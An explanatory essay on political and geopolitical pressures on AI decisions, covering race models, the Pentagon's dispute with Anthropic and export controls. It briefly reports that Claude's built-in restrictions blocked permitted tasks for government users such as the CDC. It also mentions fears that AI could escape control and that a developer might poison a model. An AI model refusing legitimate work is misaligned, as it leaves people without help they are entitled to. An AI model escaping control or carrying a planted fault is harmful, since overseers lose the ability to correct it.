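# Electoral and geopolitical pressure on decisions about AI, and proposals for independent control

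## How elections and rivalry between states can distort decisions about AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and are known as frontier developers. Their models write software and help with scientific research, but the same abilities can help someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Some researchers also fear that a capable enough system could escape its developer's control. Work on AI safety tries to prevent these harms. Much of it is technical, but a good deal depends on people deciding whether to release a model.

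The people who make decisions about AI have concerns besides safety. A president wants to win the next election, and a defence ministry wants to stay ahead of a foreign army. A chief executive answers to investors and may have the government as a customer. These concerns can lead to less safe decisions even when everyone acts in good faith. Economists worked out much of the logic before AI became a political issue, in theories of how elections shape policy and models of races to develop a new technology.

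### Who decides what

Five decisions matter most, and in the United States they sit with surprisingly few people.

- Release: the company decides. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, take the case of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Putting a model that capable in public hands without warning, they write, would probably have broken no law. California and New York make developers publish their safety policies, but neither state licenses models.
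- Military use: the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, settles this with each supplier by contract.
- Export: the federal government decides which chips, software and technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.
- Pause: each company decides for itself when to stop training or hold back a stronger model.
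- Audit: the company largely chooses who tests its models and how much the testers see. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models before release. The European Union goes further, with a code of practice under which developers write detailed safety reports and in some cases send them to a regulator.

Congress hardly appears on this list, so the five decisions belong mostly to company executives and to officials whom the president can dismiss at will. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes how both the Biden and the Trump administrations ran AI policy mostly through the executive branch, and how little of that policy survives a change of president. Joe Biden's executive order on AI lasted until the first week of Donald Trump's second term.

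### The pull of the next election

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published "The Political Business Cycle". According to an article from the Independent Institute, the paper argues that the wish for re-election can lead a government to stimulate the economy just before a vote, with the bad effects following afterwards. Extra spending or cheap credit lowers unemployment fairly soon, while inflation takes longer to build. If voters judge a government mainly by recent months, it gains by timing the stimulus so that unemployment falls before the vote and inflation rises afterwards. Once re-elected, it can tighten policy and start the cycle again.

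Dubois, in a review of this literature, traces parts of the idea back to Johan Åkerman, who in 1947 matched American economic cycles from 1830 to 1945 to the four-year presidential calendar but offered no precise cause. Ten years later, Anthony Downs supplied the missing premise that politicians act from private interest. Nordhaus (1989) summarized the combined idea by saying that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power. Economists who looked for the cycle in actual budgets and interest rates disagreed about whether it was there, so it is not an established law of politics, but the reasoning about timing also applies to AI.

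In a hypothetical case, approving a powerful AI model brings investment and good headlines within months but carries a 10 percent chance of a serious accident, spread evenly over ten years. If an election is one year away, only about 1 percentage point of that risk falls before the vote. The official who approves the model gets most of the early credit and leaves nine tenths of the risk to whoever holds office next. This problem is arguably worse for AI than for inflation. Inflation turns up reliably, so voters can learn to expect it, but an accident with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen, and the official who took the risk then looks wise. The same timing also weakens promises to act later, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

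Money also puts pressure on decisions about AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises George Stigler's 1971 theory that firms with a concentrated stake in a rule have more reason to influence it than consumers whose stakes are small and scattered. A rule that would cost a few developers a billion dollars each gives every one of them a reason to hire lobbyists and fund candidates. The same rule may reduce a small risk for hundreds of millions of people, none of whom will donate over it. A politician who needs donations hears far more often from the developers, as candidates did in the campaigns for the 2026 US elections. The result is usually called capture, meaning that a regulator serves the firms or politicians it should be checking. In Stigler's theory, firms may also favour strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

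Voters notice some harms much more than others. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author got the figure from an AI agent, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. Even if those numbers are right, a politician cannot tell from them which decision will lose votes, because a voter may think AI is moving too fast and still choose a candidate based on rents or immigration. Harm to identifiable people, such as a child hurt by a chatbot or workers laid off from a factory, can decide an election, whereas a small chance of a catastrophe seldom does.

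Elections reward officials for decisions that look good by polling day, which can mean restricting AI too much as easily as too little. After a visible accident, officials can have more reason to block a model than to approve it. An official who approved the next model would take the blame if it failed, while nobody could identify the patients whom a blocked model might have helped. Winter and Bullock point to nuclear power, where they think heavy regulation arguably kept a clean source of energy from becoming cheap, and where hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution from the fuels burned in its place. They also expect a government that has not prepared for advanced AI to regulate it clumsily and too harshly once the public becomes frightened.

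### The pull of a rival

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange because it shows two competitors who would both like to slow down but do not. This is called a race dynamic, in which each competitor cuts safety because it fears that a rival will otherwise win.

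*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard formal account of a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. The mathematics is the same whether the teams are companies or countries. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

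A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety s, and the second team can expect s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when

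s − D = s(1 − e), which gives s = D/e.

That is the highest level of safety, up to the maximum of 1, that the leader can choose without giving the rival an incentive to reduce its own safety and take the lead. With D = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Rival's payoff from overtaking | Rival's payoff from staying behind | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
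| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The leader cannot do better at e = 0.5. If it chose s = 0.6, for example, the rival would get a payoff of only 0.3 by staying behind but nearly 0.4 by winning with safety just under 0.4. The rival would therefore cut its safety, and the leader would have to cut its own in response.

The technical gap is the same in every row of the table. Only the attitude to the rival differs, and politics can change that. A government that calls a foreign success intolerable raises e, and in the model, raising e from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same danger, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

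More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ measures how much capability counts relative to risk-taking, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Making all capabilities public can also raise the risk, to 67 percent for the same two teams, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk. Armstrong and colleagues called this result counter-intuitive, and later work has challenged it more than any other part of the model.

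### Where the 2013 model is weak

One objection is that the winner need not take everything. A country that comes second in AI may copy the leader's methods a few months later and still share in the benefits, so it loses little by coming second and its true e is low, whatever its leaders say. This seems to me to be true of most technologies, and it weakens the case for treating every lead as decisive. The objection is weaker if the first advanced system can help build the next one faster, since a small lead could then grow.

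It is also rare for anyone to know how large the gap is, because developers publish scores for the models they release and keep stronger internal models private. The formula s = D/e requires both sides to agree on D. The abstract of *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, in Oxford's research archive, describes two opposing effects of revealing capabilities: rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) is more favourable to disclosure, reporting that public information lowers risk except where the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

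The minus sign in c − s also makes every precaution a handicap, but a reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, pointed out that a team may need some safety for its system to work in the real world at all. For example, an army has no use for a targeting system that ignores orders, and a bank will not buy a model that leaks its files. The objection holds for reliability that buyers can observe, but it is much weaker for precautions against rare disasters, because customers cannot see those precautions and the benefits go mostly to other people.

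### What newer models add

Several economists returned to the problem in 2026. Their main change was to model decisions over time. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real competitors watch each other and can respond.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. When the risk is small compared with the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is large, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, it can also happen that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The model also lets each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, and when that suspicion is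 strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single, final choice, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has stopped while there is still time to respond. The later result is more useful for deciding what an inspector should look at, since the question in a pause is whether the other side is keeping to it. Faster detection does not always help, though, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

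A second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Risk arises only when the most advanced system is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study. At intermediate risk, there are stable outcomes with racing and with pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Disagreement about slowing down is therefore partly about the size of the risk, and two sensible governments with different estimates could reach opposite policies without either being captured or careless.

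Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when the players discount the future less. They write about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, short terms of office make a race harder to stop, because a leader who cares mostly about the next two years behaves like a player with a high discount rate.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to work out how much of AI companies' haste comes from wanting to win and how much from ignoring harm to others. The calculation covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule, chosen to serve the companies' joint interest, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1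 percent. Removing the contest for first place before changing anything else closes more than nine tenths of that difference in risk. The share falls to 65 percent when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, and to 44 percent if the starting risk is 25 percent rather than 75. The 75 percent is a judgement borrowed from a published scenario, and Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, so I would not rely on any of them. The more useful result is that one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a rule that binds them all.

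In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a bleaker result. Above a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. In its model, a government either pauses or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and losing control harms both the developer and its rival. As a rough calculation, a government with no rival in the race should race only if 85 percent of the value of winning exceeds 15 percent of the harm from catastrophe, so it should pause if catastrophe would be more than about six times as bad as winning would be good. The calculation changes if a rival is racing anyway, because pausing no longer removes the danger.

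Experiments on people are rarer than models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind, and less likely when the maximum risk to themselves was high. Their general willingness to take risks did not alone explain their choices. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result fits the theory's most important point for politics, that the fear of losing can make cautious people take risks.

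### Insulation, and five questions to ask of it

An obvious remedy for pressure from elections, donors and rivals is to insulate the decision from them. Insulation means rules that make it harder for an interested party, such as a president, a donor or a shareholder, to change a decision or remove the person who makes it. Examples include fixed terms of office and budgets that do not need yearly approval.

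Insulating decisions about AI from politics reduces voters' control over them. Voters have a good claim to decide how much risk a country should run for faster medical research or a stronger army, because that is not a purely technical question. When an election changes AI policy because the public has changed its mind, democracy is working as intended. The case for insulation is strongest where an official would have decided differently had the election been a year further off. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and they want Congress and the White House to keep real oversight of them. The Asterisk essay favours spreading power beyond the executive, but concedes that this can slow a future administration with a good policy. Independence from politics also doesn't guarantee balanced rules. Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which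 oversees American reactors, as an independent body, and critics of nuclear overregulation still count its rules among their main complaints.

Much therefore depends on how a particular body is built. Five questions bring that out:

1. Who appoints and removes its members? A US president nominates federal judges, but only Congress can remove one, by impeachment.
2. Who pays for it? Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it nonpartisan technical advice, and cut off the money in 1995, as Asterisk recounts.
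3. What is its mandate? The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the US government, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to write it into law with a wider remit.
4. What information can it demand? *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that private verifiers have a right to companies' information and may report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that no developer can pass by withholding records.
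5. Do its decisions bind? Six technology companies accepted safety audits in a White House accord of September 2026, but as Gan notes, the accord sets no penalties.

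## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring its AI into the department's work. By March 2026 the department had declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Anthropic sued, and judges in California and Washington reached opposite conclusions about largely the same events.

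### How the talks broke down

Most of the undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided the first of two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had its own version, Claude Gov, under looser rules than ordinary customers get, which allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the department ruled out the two disputed uses throughout. Before March 2026 the department had not identified any supply chain risk from the company.

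In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections to using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. His worry about surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he argued too that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, if the law lets an agency read some kinds of personal record without a warrant, that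 matters little while a human analyst can read fifty files a day, but a great deal once a model can read and combine everyone's.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services, not only Anthropic's, include an "any lawful use" provision. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

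If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier's product from government systems on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were at odds because they treated Anthropic as both a security risk and a supplier the government could not do without.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and argued that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. So the dispute was mainly about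 who could rule out such uses in advance, rather than about any planned operation.

### From the announcements to the formal determination

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that already relied on it six months to do so. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

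A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would stop a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on all business with Anthropic, and they did not defend it.

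Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic dealt with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

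In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower measure than Hegseth's post had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, its lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War. Under one of the two statutes involved, they could also use it as a general tool for writing defence software. But by then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

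### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to OpenAI's published account, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept its safeguards running on the models, and a few days later it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The press reported the same week that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

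Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons outright, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause excludes them only where an existing rule already requires human control. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves every strike. OpenAI responded that its contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, even if a later secretary relaxes them. If that wording holds up, it is a real protection, but outsiders could not easily check whether the department had complied.

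In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken over Anthropic's customer, so his criticism is weak evidence about the contract. The sequence of events is better evidence of the pressure on developers. The Pentagon, as the customer, was encouraging the same race dynamic, because Hegseth could point to suppliers who asked for less, and any company that held out could expect to lose the work to one of them.

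### Two statutes and two courts

The department acted under two laws. Challenges under one must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under the other start in a trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
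| Feared conduct | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Lin held that the older law is about covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had instead stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. She wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary just because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

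Lin also found that the government's technical argument had no basis. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Michael had first told the court that the company might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

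The procedure was also faulty. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, whose office has no stake in a contract negotiation. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was running the negotiation. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. In his letters to Congress, Hegseth asserted that no milder measures were available but did not discuss any.

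The D.C. Circuit reached its result through different reasoning, which the National Law Review explains in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" in the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, only that a supplier has a certain effect on its product. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and in the majority's view this manipulates the model's design and operation even though the company does it openly and for safety reasons. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive, but thought the newer law did not require one. Both rulings could therefore be correct about the meaning of the statutes they interpreted.

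The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. The appeals court majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks for government users, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin's order describes one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

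According to Lin, the two limits in dispute were only written terms, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department. The majority was largely concerned about the future. The Associated Press (2026) quotes Katsas as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform national security work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "or otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", which is a common way to read a list. She concluded that the phrase covers only deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

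The majority can fairly point to the text, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" eight years earlier. But its reading is very broad. The National Law Review points out that it could cover a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, or one that sends out updates. Every frontier developer would fall within the law under this reading, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a bomb. Whether the law was used against them would depend mostly on whether the secretary of defence was displeased with them.

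The split did not fall entirely along party lines. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson. Because no president can remove them, judges are also freer than most officials to go against whoever appointed them.

### Whether the government was punishing speech

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing a company for what it says, though it does not give a company a right to a government contract. The courts therefore had to ask whether the department would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the clause and kept quiet.

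Lin concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". The same two limits had applied for two years without complaint, and the private talks had stayed polite. The government threatened a designation only after newspapers reported the dispute, and it punished the company the day after Amodei publicly refused. The strongest evidence is Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for treating it as a threat.

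The D.C. Circuit found no causal link. Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without suffering for it, and the department had kept seeking a deal even after the company published articles calling for limits. In the majority's view, the department changed course because Anthropic turned down a term the department considered essential.

The judges disagreed about what the continuing negotiations meant. The government argued that it would hardly have kept bargaining with a company it wanted to punish for speaking out. Lin thought the bargaining showed that officials did not really fear sabotage and would have signed a quiet deal once they had made their public point. The evidence is consistent with officials being both annoyed about the clause and angry about the publicity. But Lin's reading better explains the measures taken on 27 February, because a department that only wanted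 a supplier without conditions could have let the contract go without ordering every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

The courts also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because nobody had shown an emergency. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's need for speed and thought a hearing afterwards was enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as finding that earlier procedure "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is probably true, since he had called the decision final on social media. But it is an odd reason to excuse the lack of an earlier hearing, since a hearing matters most when the official has already made up his mind.

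### Where the dispute stood in November 2026

The September ruling left the department free to remove Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work. The scope of the bar is unclear. The standard contract clause forbids the use of excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether this would cover an accounting tool that runs on Claude. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products altogether rather than risk breaching the clause.

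On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued mainly that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wider importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to reconcile with how broadly the panel read the statute. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department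 of War* still listed the case as ongoing.

Neither side has softened its position. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. Neither court described the limits that broadly. When asked whether the Pentagon still uses Claude, Michael said that it does not do so for "war activities".

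The government's actions have not always matched its statements. CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion in a share sale when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The D.C. Circuit had already cited the company's rising value as a reason to doubt that the designation had done it much harm. Few suppliers could absorb such a loss, though, and a smaller company would probably have signed.

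### The case for elected control

The argument for the government starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not Amodei. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarizes the America First Policy Institute's brief, the only one filed in support of the government in the D.C. Circuit. The brief argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or condition an essential technology creates a danger in battle even if it never intends sabotage. Katsas made the same point more broadly when he wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must balance the competing risks.

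This argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise. A principle that lets one company refuse to support autonomous weapons also lets another refuse to help defend an ally that its owners dislike. If ten suppliers each set their own limits, a commander might not know which software would work on the day of an attack. Michael says that Anthropic offered in December 2025 to consider exceptions if the department called for permission when the need arose. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any other role in operations, but even having to call for permission would worry an officer under fire.

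Private limits are also less secure than they seem, because the company that sets them can remove them. In February 2026, the same month it defended its limits on military use, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anyone who wants lasting restrictions on surveillance or autonomous weapons would do better to seek them from Congress.

All of this supports the department's right to choose another supplier much more strongly than it supports a government-wide ban or forbidding contractors to deal with the company at all. Nobody contests that right. Amodei offered to help with the change, and Lin's ruling allows it. The best argument for going further is that Claude could return to defence systems inside a subcontractor's product. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could make a "clean break" without checking each system individually. Lin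 noted that Michael had not raised this concern in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with subcontractors.

### The case against punishing the supplier

If the government is allowed to damage the rest of a company's business because of the limits it sets, as well as stop doing business with it, those limits last only as long as officials tolerate them. A developer considering a new restriction would have to weigh the lost contract, the effect on its customers and investors, and the chance of further measures, like the one the federal government took against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Most companies would give way well before a designation, and the public would never learn which safeguards they had left out.

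The "all lawful uses" standard also offers less protection than it appears to, because much of the restraint on the military comes from policies that a secretary can rewrite without asking Congress. For example, the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons is a department directive. The Pentagon has said it has no plans for the two disputed uses, but that statement does not bind later officeholders. This is the problem of time inconsistency, and a contract term is one of the few ways to make such a promise harder to break.

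Elected control is also supposed to operate through the law. Congress gave the secretary power to exclude suppliers but required him to consult the right officials, consider milder measures and explain his decision to its committees. When he skips those steps, he is evading elected control as well as exercising it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used power.

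The two arguments are largely compatible. An elected government should decide what its army does, within the law, and a supplier should be able to decline the work without further penalty. The hard case is a supplier that nobody can replace, because its refusal would amount to a veto. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors suggests that Anthropic could be replaced.

### Who could judge whether the model is ready

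Whether Claude was too unreliable to run lethal autonomous weapons, as Amodei said, is a question of fact that neither court had to decide. Anthropic knows its model best, but it has a reputation for caution to protect. The department wants the capability, and the official who assessed the risk of using Anthropic was also negotiating with the company.

Before a new version of Claude goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies already check its security and test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not supervise this work. Such tests can show that a model summarises intelligence reports well, but they fall far short of showing that it can tell a soldier from a farmer through smoke.

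If the Pentagon wanted 95 percent confidence that a model picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials, even if the model made no mistakes. This is because a model with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 still has a 5 percent chance of completing that many trials without an error. The trials would have to resemble real combat, including an enemy who is trying to fool the system. Since a new version of Claude replaces the old one completely, testers would have to repeat much of the work with each release.

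The Pentagon has an office for this kind of question, that of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The office tests whether weapons work in realistic conditions with ordinary troops operating them. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at any time, but must tell Congress why. The director reports directly to the secretary and can see any department record that the work requires. A major weapon cannot go into full production until Congress has the director's report, but the department may then proceed even if the weapon did badly.

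On paper the testing office is reasonably independent, but it has little protection against its own department. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He described some of its functions as redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. Some may well have been redundant, since the armed services also run tests. But as secretary he is responsible for the weapons programmes that the office criticises, and he could halve its staff with a memorandum. The office kept its powers because he could not repeal the law behind it, but it lost many of the people who used them.

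The law also works better for tanks than for chatbots, because its main checkpoint is the move to full production, and a model that the department rents as a service may never reach that stage. Congress could close this gap by requiring a report from the director before any general-purpose model controls a lethal weapon without human approval, and by setting a minimum staff for the office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is outside the Pentagon and could provide technical help, but its officials also serve under the president.

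Legislators would have to settle the argument about surveillance, because it concerns whether the government should be allowed to assemble a file on every American from data it may lawfully obtain. A test office could measure how often Claude collects records that its user did not ask for, but it could not answer that question. If Congress prohibited the practice, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, whichever company supplied the model.

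## Export controls on chips and on released models

An export control can stop a company from selling to anyone abroad, whereas the Defense Department could only refuse to buy Claude or keep it out of its contractors' work. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restrict civilian technology that a foreign military could also use. BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone, or privately notify one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence.

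The Trump administration has loosened some export controls and tightened others. It allowed Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to sell better and better chips to China. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from accessing two new American models, which took both off the market for more than two weeks.

### Nvidia's chips and China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, but in April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. In July officials assured Nvidia that they would grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that no published regulation required the payment.

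The legal basis for such a payment was doubtful. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and that export control law prohibits BIS from charging licence fees.

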